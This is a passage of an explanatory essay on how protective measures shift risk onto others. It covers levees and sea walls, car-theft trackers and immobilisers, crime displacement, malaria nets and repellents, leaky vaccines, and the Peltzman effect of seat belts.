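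Much of the local dispute is about a smaller change, the height that some districts have added to their levees without permission. The Corps surveyed 205 miles of levees in Illinois, Missouri and Iowa and found that 80 miles, including parts of the Sny, were 2 to 4 feet higher than it had authorised. Jonathan Remo, a flood researcher who co-wrote the Sny study, compared the actual and authorised heights for the environmental group American Rivers. He used the Corps's $500,000 model and left its settings unchanged, according to ProPublica's *New Model Shows Towns on the Wrong Side of an Illinois Levee*.

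In a flood as large as that of 1993, the extra height would keep more than 16 feet of water off some of the land behind the levees. Remo told the Missouri radio station KBIA (2018) that the river in Pike County, Missouri, would be between half a foot and 1.7 feet higher than if the levees were at their approved height. ProPublica's *How Overbuilt Levees Along the Upper Mississippi River Push Floods Onto Others* includes a map showing that the river would be about 1.5 feet higher in parts of downtown Hannibal. The map also shows that backwater from higher levees downstream would cause about a foot of extra flooding in the Indian Graves district.

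These figures are consistent with the 8 feet at Hannibal, because Remo's comparison removes only the unauthorised height, while the earlier one removes the Sny levees altogether. People on both sides doubt his results. A Sny commissioner called the model "merely an educated guess" and preferred to rely on the river's history. Pike County's emergency manager thought the model underestimated the flooding he had seen.

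### What homebuyers pay

Economists have looked for this transfer of risk in house prices. Bradt and Aldy (2025), in *Private Benefits from Public Investment in Climate Adaptation and Resilience*, compared sales of the same homes before and after the US Army Corps of Engineers built a levee nearby. They estimate that levees raise the value of protected homes by 3 to 4% and lower the value of some homes in nearby areas by 1 to 5%.

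Bradt and Aldy's 2023 draft of the paper covers 80 levee projects since 1990 and about 1.2 million sales of homes that sold more than once, either behind a levee or within five miles of the protected area. It uses homes that are far from water and have no levee to estimate how prices in the area would have moved without the project. If, for example, these homes gained 10% in value while protected homes gained 13% and unprotected homes by the river gained 8%, the levee's protection would be worth 3% and the added risk would cost the riverside homes 2%.

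The draft's estimates were a gain of 2.8% and a loss of 1.1%. Across all the projects, these came to $862 million of gains and $631 million of losses, so the losses were about 73% of the gains. That share is only a rough guide, because the later paper's percentages are different. The losses averaged 1.3% for homes within a tenth of a mile of water and 0.8% when the group included homes up to three tenths of a mile away, as one would expect if the river caused them.

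Relative to their incomes, poorer owners gained more from protection and lost more from the added risk. In the draft, protection was worth about 10 to 12% of a year's income to protected households in the poorest fifth and 5 to 6% to those in the richest fifth. Exposed households lost about 4 to 5% of a year's income in the poorest fifth and 2 to 3% in the richest. There was little difference between racial groups when the levees were built. Afterwards, buyers behind the levees became more likely to be white or Asian, while Black buyers became more common in the unprotected areas closest to the water.

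Local politics may encourage levees that do more harm than good. In 30% of the projects, the added risk reached a county other than the one the levee protected. A local government that helps pay for a levee benefits from higher property values and tax revenue, but has little financial reason to count losses in another county.

House prices are an imperfect measure of flood risk because they also depend on what buyers know about the risk and what they have to pay for insurance. American buyers tend to underestimate flood risk, which would make both the gains and the losses look too small. But part of the gain may come from changes in insurance rather than less damage. When a levee meets federal standards, the government often takes the area off its map of high-risk zones. Premiums then fall, and homeowners with federally backed mortgages no longer have to buy flood insurance. The estimates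 also leave out businesses, roads, deaths and crops. Leaving out crops matters a great deal for a levee like the Sny, where most of the benefit goes to farming.

### Sea walls around a bay

A tide enters a bay as a long, low wave. On a low shore, the wave spreads over marshes and flats, where friction slows it and some of the water stays for a while. If a wall stops the wave there, more of its water and energy reach other parts of the bay. The oceanographer Ming Li explains in Scientific American's *Walling Off One Coastal Area Can Flood Another* that the effect is small on an open coast, because the water has many other places to go.

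Michelle Hummel and colleagues estimated the effect for San Francisco Bay in *Economic evaluation of sea-level rise adaptation strongly influenced by hydrodynamic feedbacks* (2021). They divided about 1,000 miles of shoreline into 30 sections and simulated a wall along each, with higher seas and the highest tides of the year. Walls did the most harm elsewhere when they closed off wide, low valleys. Steep shores store little water, so a wall there displaces less of it.

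The worst case was a wall along the low land near San Jose, at the southern end of the bay. With the sea about 6.5 feet (2 m) higher than now, the wall would push an extra 36 million cubic metres of water onto other shores during a single high tide and cause an extra $723 million of damage there. Some of the flooding would be near Napa, about 60 miles away. Scientific American cites a state projection that the sea could rise by as much as seven feet by 2100, so this scenario is close to the upper end of that projection. It also assumes that the other communities don't build defences.

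These figures give the harm to others but not the damage the wall would prevent in San Jose, so they don't show whether total damage would rise. Hummel's team did make that comparison for Highway 37, which runs beside tidal marshes on the bay's northern shore and already floods in severe storms. Raising the road on a levee would keep the tide out of the marshes and increase total damage around the bay by $293 million in a single high tide, which puts the ratio above 1. A causeway would raise the road just as well and let the water pass underneath.

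A 2025 study led by the US Geological Survey, *Mitigating Flood Risks in Urban Estuaries*, used a different model of the bay and, like Hummel's team, found that hardened shorelines can raise water levels. The USGS summary of the study doesn't estimate the damage in dollars, so the dollar figures rest on the Hummel team's model alone.

### Building higher than the neighbours

If one district's levee puts more water on the next, that district has a reason to build higher too. Hannibal is an example. The Corps had just finished a flood wall there when the 1993 flood came within 27 inches of the top, and workers hurriedly added 3 feet. The town came close to flooding again in 2008 and 2013. When John Lyng, a former mayor, heard that neighbouring districts had raised their levees beyond the approved height, he began campaigning for a taller wall, which could push water towards others.

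Many of these increases happen gradually. During a flood, a district may pile sandbags on its levee. It is supposed to remove them afterwards, but some districts don't. By 2018 the Corps had spent ten years trying to make the Sny district lower its levees, and the district was lobbying Congress to weaken the Corps' authority.

*Flood Your Neighbors*, a conference paper by Wang, looks for this kind of competition after the 1993 flood. It compares flooded and unflooded counties, counties with and without levees, and the years before and after the flood. In the preliminary results, levees in flooded counties became higher, especially in counties downstream of others that had levees. The number of farms and the area of cropland fell most in flooded counties that had no levees but bordered counties that did.

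Competition would produce this pattern, but there are other explanations. The counties downstream may have had a worse flood and raised their levees for that reason alone. Counties without levees were unprotected, so they might have lost more farmland whatever their neighbours had built. Wang's comparison with similar counties reduces these problems, but it can't show how much of the water in a particular field was there because of someone else's levee.

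### A city and farmland on opposite banks

Stopping the competition doesn't necessarily mean giving everyone the same protection. Croghan models a stretch of river with a city on one bank, where a flood would cause $500 million of damage, and farmland on the other, where it would cause $100 million. For each pair of levee heights, she adds the yearly cost of the levees to the expected damage from overtopping. In her model, only the side with the lower levee floods, unless the levees are the same height, in which case both sides do.

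The table compares the cheapest pair of equal levees with the cheapest pair overall. The money is in millions of dollars a year.

| | Equal levees | Unequal levees |
|---|---|---|
| Height on the farm side | 14.5 m | 10.25 m |
| Height on the city side | 14.5 m | 10.5 m |
| Expected damage to farmland | 1.0 | 5.5 |
| Expected damage to the city | 5.0 | 0 |
| Cost of the levees | 25.0 | 14.1 |
| Total cost | 31.0 | 19.6 |

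The unequal levees cost society much less overall, but nearly all of the saving comes from building lower levees. Compared with the equal pair, they reduce the city's expected damage by $5 million and increase the farmers' by $4.5 million, or 0.9 times as much. If a flood would do $300 million of damage to the farmland instead of $100 million, the farmers' increase is 2.4 times the city's reduction. A plan that minimises total cost can therefore increase flood damage. In that case, the unequal levees are still cheaper in total, but they raise expected flood damage from $4 million to $7.5 million a year.

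The model assumes that a levee only 25 cm higher than the one opposite protects the city completely, which Croghan admits is unrealistic. It also assumes that any overtopping causes the full damage, however deep the water gets. So if both levees were 10.25 m high and the city added 25 cm to its own, the farmers' expected damage wouldn't change, because they would already lose everything in any flood that overtopped their levee. In reality, they would get deeper water. The farmers' loss in the table comes entirely from having a lower levee than they would under the equal plan.

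Croghan suggests that the city could compensate the farmers by buying an easement, a permanent right to flood their land. She sets the price at half of the potential farm damage, or $2.5 million a year. That covers only a little over half of the $4.5 million that the farmers lose compared with the equal levees. But the unequal plan saves more than $11 million a year, so the city and its partners could cover the farmers' full loss and still save money.

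### When protection attracts building

A levee can also increase flood losses without sending water to anyone else. People build on land that seems safe, so a flood that overtops the levee does more damage. Researchers call this the levee effect. Croghan illustrates it with a town where a flood would do $100 million of damage and the defences fail once every ten years on average, which makes the expected loss $10 million a year. A better levee that fails once in a hundred years cuts this to $1 million. If the town then grows until a flood would do $500 million of damage, the expected loss rises to $5 million a year. That is half the original loss, but each flood does five times as much damage.

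Nicholas Pinter, who led the Sny study, considers Natomas, on the edge of Sacramento, a mistake of this kind. After a levee was built around a largely undeveloped floodplain, developers put up buildings worth billions of dollars behind it.

One reason for such decisions is that governments find it hard to leave people unprotected once they have moved in. In *Time Consistent Infrastructure Investments*, Ouazad and Kahn (2025) simulate a government that can't commit in advance to letting its levees decay. It builds a much larger system than a government that can, and three to four times as many people move onto the floodplain. The evidence from actual levees is less clear. After a 1936 law started a wave of federal levee building, house prices rose in protected areas, but population density rose or fell depending on how they did the analysis.

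The levee effect mostly harms the people behind the levee, so in the accounting used for other safety measures it reduces b and leaves e unchanged. But it can also harm third parties, because taxpayers elsewhere help pay for disaster relief, and a growing town has more reason to raise its levee again, which sends more floodwater to its neighbours.

### Giving the water somewhere to go

Defenders of levees can argue that many are worth building even though they raise the water elsewhere. If a levee protects a city centre and the extra water goes onto pasture, total damage falls sharply. Pinter himself calls levees useful and necessary. He thinks they make sense where people and valuable buildings are already concentrated behind them, as in downtown Sacramento. The Sny levees are harder to justify because they protect mainly farmland and raise the river at a town.

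Other designs protect people while shifting less risk onto others. One is to set the levee further back. In the invented valley above, a levee that closes off 50 m of the width instead of 200 m raises the water by about 16 cm instead of 70 cm, but it also leaves a 150 m strip unprotected. Another is a bypass, such as the Yolo Bypass near Sacramento, which diverts floodwater onto farmland and a wildlife area before it can reach the city. Public agencies bought easements on such land, and farmers there can grow crops outside the winter flood season.

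In San Francisco Bay, Hummel's team found that letting selected low-lying areas flood could reduce damage around the rest of the bay. In the USGS simulations, restored wetlands lowered high water by up to 20 cm in some places. Floodgates across parts of the bay also lowered the peaks when operators closed them near slack tide, when the current is weakest. But local measures like these work only up to about 1 m of sea-level rise. Beyond that, according to the study, the bay would need larger defences that its communities plan together.

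Stored water still has to go on somebody's land, but a government can choose the land in advance and pay for its use, as the United States did when it paid Canada $64.4 million for flood protection from dams on the upper Columbia River. Payment doesn't always reach the people who get flooded. In the 1930s the US Army Corps of Engineers bought the right to flood a stretch of Missouri farmland, the Birds Point–New Madrid Floodway, to relieve pressure on the levees around Cairo, Illinois. A major flood in 1937 covered the homes and fields there. The Corps had paid the landowners, but most of the residents were sharecroppers, who farmed the land for a share of the harvest, and they bore most of the damage.

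## The case that protection usually helps bystanders

Research on crime and infectious disease suggests that protecting some people often makes others safer too. A thief can give up stealing and a mosquito can die, and then nobody bears the harm they would have caused. Protection tends to hurt other people when the thief or mosquito can move on to them. By contrast, a levee leaves just as much water in the river, and a heavier car doesn't change the closing speed of a crash, so much of the harm that the protected people avoid falls on someone else.

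### What a thief can see

Shavell (1991), in *Individual Precautions to Prevent Theft*, compares iron bars on a window with a safe inside the house. A burglar can see the bars from the street, so he may choose the house next door. Shavell calls this the diversion effect. A burglar who can't see the safe is as likely to break in as before, but he leaves with less. If enough houses have safes, burglars can expect to get little from any house, so they commit fewer burglaries. This deterrence effect also protects houses that have no safe.

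In Shavell's model, each household chooses a level of precaution, x, that minimises its expected loss plus the cost of the precaution:

p(x | x′) × s(x) + x

Here s(x) is the amount a thief takes once inside a house with precaution level x, and p(x | x′) is the chance that a thief enters when the household chooses x and all others choose x′. If precautions are visible, a higher x lowers the household's p because thieves go elsewhere. If they are hidden, one household's choice has no effect on p. Thieves keep stealing until the effort of one more theft equals what they expect to gain from it. When s falls in every house, they stop sooner, and p falls for everyone.

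Visible precautions can deter crime as well as divert it. If every house on a street had bars, a burglar would have no reason to move next door and might give up. Shavell shows that either effect can be larger, so theory alone can't settle whether the neighbours of well-protected houses end up worse off.

### A hidden tracker in American cars

Lojack, a tracker for stolen cars, is a nearly pure case of hidden protection. The installer hides a small radio transmitter in one of about twenty places in the car, and the company forbids any outward sign of it. When the owner reports a theft, the police switch on the transmitter remotely and follow its signal. *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that police recovered 95% of stolen cars with Lojack, compared with roughly 60% of all stolen cars. The average loss was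 about $1,000 with the device and $4,000 without it.

Lojack needs the cooperation of local police, so the company entered one market at a time. It started in Massachusetts in 1986 and had reached 12 markets by the end of 1994. Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, estimated how car theft changed when Lojack arrived. According to *Lojack*, a set of lecture slides on the study, their data covered 57 cities of more than 250,000 people from 1981 to 1994 and included local economic conditions, policing and the age of the population. They assumed that a thief can't tell which cars have the device, so they counted any fall in total thefts as a benefit to people other than the buyer.

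Car theft fell sharply in central cities and more modestly in the rest of the state. In central cities, every three Lojacks prevented about one theft a year. At $4,000 a theft, each device would be worth about $1,300 a year to others. *The Role of Private Action in Controlling Crime* (Cook and MacDonald 2011) gives a similar figure from the study. Rates of other crimes hardly changed, so there was no sign that car thieves had turned to burglary. Buyers and their insurers received less than a tenth of the total benefit, which leaves people with too little reason to buy the device.

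The effect is surprisingly large, given that only about 2% of cars in an area had Lojack five years after it was introduced there. The likely explanation is that professional thieves steal so many cars. If 3% of cars have a hidden tracker, the probability that a thief who steals n cars at random takes at least one with a tracker is 1 − 0.97ⁿ. That is 3% for a teenager who steals one car, 78% for a professional who steals 50 a year, and 95% for one who steals 100. The police made arrests three times as often when a stolen car had Lojack. A tracker could also lead them to a "chop shop", where thieves strip cars for parts, and NBER credits Lojack with the breakup of 53 chop shops in Los Angeles alone.

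The exact size of Lojack's effect is open to doubt, because electronic immobilisers, which stop an engine from starting without the right key, may also have reduced theft. In *The great American car crime decline*, Farrell (2025) attributes the national fall in car theft since the early 1990s to immobilisers. General Motors began fitting them to its most-stolen models in 1986, the year Lojack went on sale. It sold those models all over the country, so comparing cities should remove most of the immobilisers' effect. But immobilisers may have made more difference in the cities with Lojack, which had 18 thefts a year per 1,000 residents, compared with an average of 12 across the whole sample.

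Ayres himself later questioned one of the study's assumptions. In *Freakonomics of Car Theft* (2007), he describes a night with the New Haven police when they tracked a stolen car to the home of the owner's cousin. The owner had arranged the theft to claim the insurance and didn't know his used car had Lojack. Ayres guesses that Lojack stops many people from "stealing" their own cars. If so, some of the prevented thefts would be frauds by Lojack owners.

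Fraud prevention can explain only a small part of the result. By preventing fraud, a Lojack can reduce theft reports by at most its own car's chance of being reported stolen, probably a few per cent a year, whereas Ayres and Levitt estimate that each device prevents a third of a theft.

### The same tracker in Mexico

When Lojack came to Mexico, Ford was its only customer. Ford installed it free in selected new models, beginning with the Windstar minivan in the state of Jalisco in 2001. It added three more states in 2002, including the capital. The transmitter was still hidden, but dealers advertised the device heavily, so thieves could learn which models had it.

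Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, studied thefts that Mexican insurers recorded from 1999 to 2004. He compared each group of cars with its own past, allowing for trends in each state. The usual comparison between protected and unprotected cars would have been misleading if theft had moved to the unprotected ones. The ranges in the table are approximate 95% intervals calculated from his standard errors.

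| Cars | Thefts a year before Lojack | Estimated change | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lojack models in Lojack states | 247 | −119 | −123 to −115 |
| Lojack models in other states | 42 | +22 | +12 to +32 |
| Other models in Lojack states | 3,873 | −298 | −761 to +165 |
| Other models in other states | 824 | +42 | −54 to +138 |

The risk of theft fell by 48% for cars with Lojack and rose by 52% for the same models in states without it. In the nearest of those states, within about 320 km, the risk rose by 156%. Gonzalez-Navarro attributes the shift to the trade in stolen parts, since someone who wants parts for a Windstar has to get them from a Windstar.

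The 22 additional thefts equal 18% of the 119 that Lojack prevented, an external-to-internal ratio of 0.18. On these figures, total theft fell but some owners were worse off. A car theft in Mexico could also put the driver in danger, since thieves took over half of stolen vehicles at gunpoint.

The 18% covers only the displacement that Gonzalez-Navarro could detect. He found no clear evidence that theft had moved to other models, but there were so many of these that even a small percentage change in their thefts would matter. His estimate for the Lojack states is compatible with 165 more thefts of other models a year, which would cancel the entire benefit, but also with a large fall in those thefts.

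After the first year, owners had to pay about $100 a year to keep the tracking service, and only 60% did. The reduction in theft shrank only slightly, from 51% in a car's first year to 44% in its second. Perhaps thieves didn't know that some owners had dropped the service. If they did know, then like American thieves, they couldn't tell which of these cars had a working tracker.

### When the easy targets run out

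Immobilisers divert thieves to other cars, at least at first, as one would expect of a device that makes a car hard to steal but doesn't help the police to catch anyone. Farrell compares General Motors models that received immobilisers from 1986 with similar cars that didn't. Between 1983–88 and 1992–95, annual thefts per 1,000 new cars fell from 9.5 to 2.1 in the first group and barely changed in the second (4.5 to 4.3). But as General Motors and Ford protected their riskiest models, theft rates rose for Chryslers and Hondas. In Britain, thieves turned to older cars.

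A Dutch study that Farrell discusses attributed 60% of the fall in car theft in the Netherlands to immobilisers, or 40% after allowing for displacement. By this estimate, a third of the apparent benefit was theft shifted to other people's cars. Farrell argues that the figure overstates long-term displacement, because displacement was measured when many older cars still had no immobiliser. Twenty years after the device appeared, almost 90% of Dutch cars had one, which left thieves with few alternatives.

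Another reason displacement is usually incomplete, according to Cook and MacDonald, is that some thieves are unskilled opportunists who give up when cars become too hard to steal. Juveniles made up 44% of those arrested for car theft in the United States in 1994 but only 25% in 2006, a larger drop than for other property crimes. Professionals can move on to older and cheaper cars, but this makes theft less profitable even for them.

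American car theft fell by about 80% between 1990 and 2020, which would not have happened if thieves had just moved from one car to the next. Farrell's view that immobilisers caused the whole decline is harder to accept, since robbery and burglary also fell steeply. He suggests that less car theft may have reduced other crime, but the declines may instead share other causes. Even though total theft fell over the thirty years, people who owned unprotected cars in the early 1990s may have faced a higher risk of theft at the time.

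### How researchers measure displacement

Much of the research on displacement looks at whether crime moves from one place to another. Researchers compare the area where the police or property owners take action with a buffer zone around it and a control area further away. A rise in crime in the buffer zone relative to the control area suggests displacement, while a fall suggests a positive spillover, which criminologists call a "diffusion of benefits".

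Suppose burglaries fall from 100 to 60 in the target area, from 200 to 190 in the buffer zone, and by 10% in the control area. Without the measure, one would have expected 90 burglaries in the target area and 180 in the buffer zone. The measure therefore prevented 30 burglaries in the target area but added 10 in the buffer zone, even though burglaries fell there too, so displacement offset a third of the benefit.

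Cook and MacDonald describe a 2009 review by Guerette and Bowers of 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which means changing places or objects to make crime harder or riskier. Displacement was about as common as the spread of benefits, and when crime moved, the increase elsewhere was usually smaller than the reduction in the target area.

The evidence for police patrols is more favourable. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 65 studies of extra policing in small places with a lot of crime, such as a street corner or a block. Of the 78 tests in these studies, 62 found notable reductions in crime or disorder. Benefits were more likely to spread to the surrounding area than crime was to move there. One plausible reason is that offenders notice more police but don't know where the extra patrols stop, much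 as American thieves don't know which cars have Lojack.

Reviews of larger areas have had similar results. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* found that displacement was uncommon in 43 studies of areas larger than hot spots. Together, these reviews make it very unlikely that preventing a crime in one place usually just causes another nearby. They are weaker evidence that displacement is negligible, because small or distant increases in crime are hard to detect.

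In the invented example, chance alone would make the number of burglaries in the buffer zone vary by about 14 from year to year (roughly the square root of 190). A single study therefore couldn't detect the 10 displaced burglaries, even though they cancelled a third of the benefit. Combining studies reduces this problem, but it doesn't help when crime moves beyond the buffer zone. Mexican car theft moved to other states, far outside any buffer zone of a few streets. The error is worse if crime moves into the control area, because the comparison then makes the measure look more successful than it was.

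Offenders can also switch to other crimes. Convictions for theft in the Mexican states with Lojack rose by about 10%, although the increase could have been due to chance. Gonzalez-Navarro couldn't tell whether the police were catching more car thieves or car thieves had switched to stealing other things.

Police patrols also differ from most private protection because an officer can arrest a burglar, which stops him from robbing anyone else for a while. A lock or an alarm usually just makes him leave. The favourable results for policing are therefore only limited evidence that protecting one house doesn't put its neighbours at risk.

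### Bed nets and repellents

A mosquito can pick up malaria parasites from one person and pass them to another. An untreated bed net keeps mosquitoes off the person sleeping under it, but leaves them hungry and free to bite someone else. A net treated with insecticide can kill them when they land on it.

Insecticide-treated bed nets also protect people who don't have them, because the nets kill mosquitoes, and a mosquito must survive about ten days after picking up the malaria parasite before it can infect anyone. If 90% of mosquitoes survive each day, 35% survive for ten days. If treated nets lower daily survival to 80%, only 11% survive that long, a drop of more than two-thirds.

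William Hawley and colleagues (2003), in *Community-wide effects of permethrin-treated bed nets*, looked for this benefit in a large randomised trial in western Kenya. Children in homes without nets were less likely to die, and had less anaemia and fewer severe parasite infections, if they lived within 300 m of homes with nets. The protection was about as strong as in the villages that received nets, and it increased with the proportion of nearby homes that had them. The team concluded that, where many people use treated nets, most of the benefit comes from the nets' effect on the mosquito population, not from the barrier around the bed.

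The effect doesn't appear everywhere. In the Gambia, Martha Quiñones and colleagues (1998) found that treated nets did not reduce village mosquito populations, perhaps because mosquitoes flew in from other villages. Many mosquitoes have also become resistant to pyrethroids, the insecticides most often used on nets. If fewer mosquitoes die on contact, neighbours should benefit less.

Repellents keep mosquitoes away from the user without killing them. Marta Maia and colleagues (2013), in *Do Topical Repellents Divert Mosquitoes within a Community?*, gave households in three Tanzanian villages either a lotion containing the repellent DEET or a dummy lotion. When every household in a village had the repellent, their homes had 61% fewer resting mosquitoes than when no household had it. When 80% of households had the repellent, homes with the dummy lotion had more than four times as many mosquitoes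 as homes in a village where nobody used repellent.

Suppose a village has 100 homes with 10 mosquitoes each when nobody uses repellent. At 80% coverage, the 20 homes without it would gain about 630 mosquitoes. If the other 80 homes had the full 61% reduction, they would lose about 490. That is about 1.3 mosquitoes gained for each one lost, so diversion between homes can't account for the whole increase. Some of the extra mosquitoes may otherwise have rested outdoors, or the estimated increase may be too high. The study counted mosquitoes, not bites or malaria cases, so it shows that repellent can divert mosquitoes to other people's homes but not how much illness this causes.

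### Vaccines that block transmission and vaccines that don't

Most familiar vaccines protect other people by making the vaccinated less likely to catch an infection and pass it on. Suppose each infected person would infect R₀ others in a population where nobody is immune. If a share c of the population has a vaccine that blocks a fraction E of transmission, each case leads to about this many new ones:

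R = R₀ × (1 − cE)

An outbreak dies out when each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. If each would infect four others in a population with no immunity (an R₀ of 4), and the vaccine blocks all transmission, this requires vaccinating more than 75% of people. Lower coverage still helps the unvaccinated. In a simple model where people mix at random, this epidemic would infect 98% of people if nobody were vaccinated. With 60% coverage, it would infect 64% of the unvaccinated. Epidemiologists call this reduction in risk to unvaccinated people "herd protection".

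Mark Loeb and colleagues (2010) tested whether vaccinating children against flu protects the people around them. In farming colonies of Hutterites, a religious community, in western Canada, they gave children in some colonies a flu vaccine and children in others a hepatitis A vaccine, which has no effect on flu. Among people who had not received the flu vaccine, vaccinating the children reduced confirmed flu by an estimated 61%. The plausible range is wide, from 8% to 83%, but the colonies were assigned at random, so other differences between them are unlikely to explain the result.

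Vaccines against Marek's disease, a viral infection of chickens, can have the opposite effect because they keep infected chickens alive without stopping them from spreading the virus. Normally, a strain that kills its host quickly has little time to spread. *Imperfect Vaccination Can Enhance the Transmission of Highly Virulent Pathogens* (Read et al., 2015) tested whether vaccination removes this limit.

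In one experiment, researchers infected vaccinated and unvaccinated chickens with strains of a virus that varied in deadliness. Unvaccinated birds with the deadliest strains died within about ten days and shed little virus. Vaccinated birds lived much longer and shed far more. When the researchers housed the infected vaccinated birds with unvaccinated ones, the deadly strains spread to the unvaccinated birds and killed them. The vaccine protected the birds that received it but exposed others to strains that would otherwise have died out.

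Marek's disease had become more severe over the decades in which farmers vaccinated against it, but Read's team did not claim to have shown that vaccination caused this. Their experiments showed that vaccination lets very deadly strains persist, but did not show why those strains first appeared. The team also did not find the same effect in people, and they left open whether any human vaccine carries this risk. Their concern was with vaccines that prevent illness without preventing transmission.

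Many human vaccines, such as those against measles and polio, have greatly reduced transmission. A vaccine that only partly blocks transmission (any E above zero in the formula) can still protect others, provided that vaccinated people don't stay infectious for much longer. Marek's disease was unusual because its deadliest strains killed unvaccinated birds before they could infect many others. Few human infections kill so many people so early, so keeping patients alive usually adds much less to the spread. The chicken experiments therefore justify checking whether a new vaccine reduces transmission, but they give little reason to expect ordinary vaccination to harm the unvaccinated.

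### Destroying a threat or deflecting it

Measures tend to help bystanders when they destroy a threat or deter it everywhere. Treated nets kill mosquitoes, and hidden trackers make every car riskier to steal. Measures that visibly deflect a threat tend to harm bystanders, because the threat can move to someone else. A mosquito that avoids a person wearing repellent can bite another, a thief who knows which cars have trackers can take one without, and someone whom one AI model refuses to help can try another.

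The same device can protect bystanders or shift harm onto them. A treated net stops killing mosquitoes if they become resistant, and Lojack began to push theft onto other owners once the public knew which cars had it. Deflection may move only part of the harm. Most of the thefts that Lojack prevented in Mexico did not reappear among the same models elsewhere. A measure can also endanger others without deflecting harm, as the Marek's vaccine does by keeping infectious birds alive.

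A prosecutor of car thieves who commented on *Freakonomics of Car Theft* thought a fake Lojack sticker would protect a car quite well. The sticker might protect that car, but only by sending the thief to another one, and it wouldn't help the police find him if he stole the other car.

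## The case that people use protection to take more risk

People can also take more risk because they are protected. A driver with a seat belt and good brakes may drive faster, which cancels some of the safety he gained and puts the cyclist he overtakes in more danger. Economists often call such risk compensation the Peltzman effect. Most researchers accept that it could happen, but they disagree about whether it is large enough to matter on real roads and who gets hurt.

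### Safer cars and the price of risky driving

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required several safety features in new cars. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists seat belts for everyone in the car, an energy-absorbing steering column, a stronger windscreen, a dual braking system and a padded instrument panel. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without such devices. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman objected that drivers might change how they drove.

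Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, summarises Peltzman's theory that drivers weigh the time saved by risky driving, which they can use to earn money, against the expected loss from a crash. A safer car reduces that loss, so drivers take more risk, just as they might drive more if petrol became cheaper. In this theory, drivers get shorter journeys but less extra safety than the engineers predicted, while pedestrians face faster traffic without the protection of a seat belt.

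Suppose seat belts halve a driver's chance of dying in a crash, but drivers who wear them have 10% more crashes. The driver's risk of death then falls by 45%, since 0.5 × 1.1 = 0.55. Crashes would have to double to cancel the whole benefit to drivers. If pedestrians' risk is proportional to the number of crashes, it rises by 10%.

The effect on total deaths depends on how many people die inside and outside cars. Cohen and Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003), put American road deaths at roughly 35,000 a year among car occupants and 5,000 among people outside cars. If nobody had worn a belt before and everyone started to, a 10% rise in crashes would mean 15,750 fewer deaths inside cars and 500 more outside, an external-to-internal ratio of about 0.03. Crashes would have to rise by 78% to cancel the benefit. The equipment of the 1960s offered much less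 protection than this, partly because many people didn't wear their belts. If it cut deaths by as much as the engineers thought, about 20% more crashes would have cancelled the benefit.

### The 1975 result and its critics

Peltzman used trends in published death figures, and economic and other variables, to estimate what the death rate would have been without the regulations. The actual rate was no lower. His most confident conclusion, quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), was that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate". The rules appeared to have saved some car occupants but caused more pedestrian deaths and nonfatal accidents.

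That would be a risk transfer, but Peltzman describes the result differently in Peltzman and Strong's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, a 2016 interview. He says the rules caused more accidents but milder ones, so the number of drivers killed stayed the same. In this version, drivers traded all their extra protection against death for something else, such as speed, and any additional pedestrian deaths would have raised the total number of deaths.

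Peltzman's method depends heavily on the estimate of what the death rate would have been without the devices. If the devices cut deaths by a sixth, but the predicted death rate was a sixth too low, the devices would appear to have done nothing. Robertson rejected Peltzman's assumptions, model and data, and argued that other evidence didn't support his theory of how people drive.

*Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States* (Robertson, 1981) examined 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes between 1975 and 1978. After adjusting for the type and age of the vehicle, Robertson estimated that the federal standards had prevented about 37,000 deaths over the four years. Cars that met the standards also had somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, whereas Peltzman's theory predicts more. This makes it hard to believe that extra pedestrian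 deaths offset all the occupant lives saved. Drivers may still have taken more risk, because better brakes should save pedestrians and could hide a modest change in driving.

In *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (1984), Crandall and Graham used figures for successive years, as Peltzman had. They found some compensation, but the direct benefits of the equipment were much larger. Peltzman now calls his 1975 study "a primitive piece of work" and says he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in to redo it. He also says that his critics accept the basic theory and dispute only the size of the response, which is true of Crandall and Graham but not of Robertson.

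### Seat-belt laws and people outside the car

Seat belts don't protect pedestrians, so if more pedestrians die when more drivers wear belts, and nothing else has changed, the likely reason is that drivers have become less careful. Such evidence measures the harm to third parties, but it is indirect, as *The Peltzman Hypothesis Revisited* (1993) points out, because it doesn't measure how anyone drives.

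Early studies of seat-belt laws disagreed about whether drivers compensated by taking more risk. Cohen and Einav list several that found compensation, including one by Harvey and Durbin (1986), in which deaths outside the car rose, and one by Asch and colleagues (1991), in which fewer people died per accident but accidents became more common. Many of these studies compared deaths before and after a single law, so they couldn't separate its effect from other changes at the time.

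American states passed seat belt laws at different times, which allows a better comparison. New York's came first, in December 1984, and by the end of 1997 every state but New Hampshire had adopted one. Cohen and Einav collected figures on belt use and road deaths for 1983 to 1997. Primary enforcement, which lets the police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, raised belt use by about 22 percentage points. Secondary enforcement, which allows a fine only when the police have stopped the driver for something else, raised it by about 11.

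People have more reason to wear a belt where the roads are dangerous, so a simple comparison of states can mislead. States with more belt use had more deaths both inside and outside cars, which seems to support Peltzman and even to suggest that belts are useless. To deal with this problem, Cohen and Einav first compared each state with itself over time, then used only the changes in belt use that the laws had produced. They found that a 1% increase in belt use reduced occupant deaths by about 0.13% and had no significant effect on deaths outside the car. A smaller set of data on accidents, covering 17 states over six years, also showed no significant effect.

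When Cohen and Einav related deaths directly to the laws, one result didn't fit: in one version of the analysis, deaths outside the car were about 9% higher after a state introduced primary enforcement. The increase disappeared in another version, and they thought something other than belt use must explain it.

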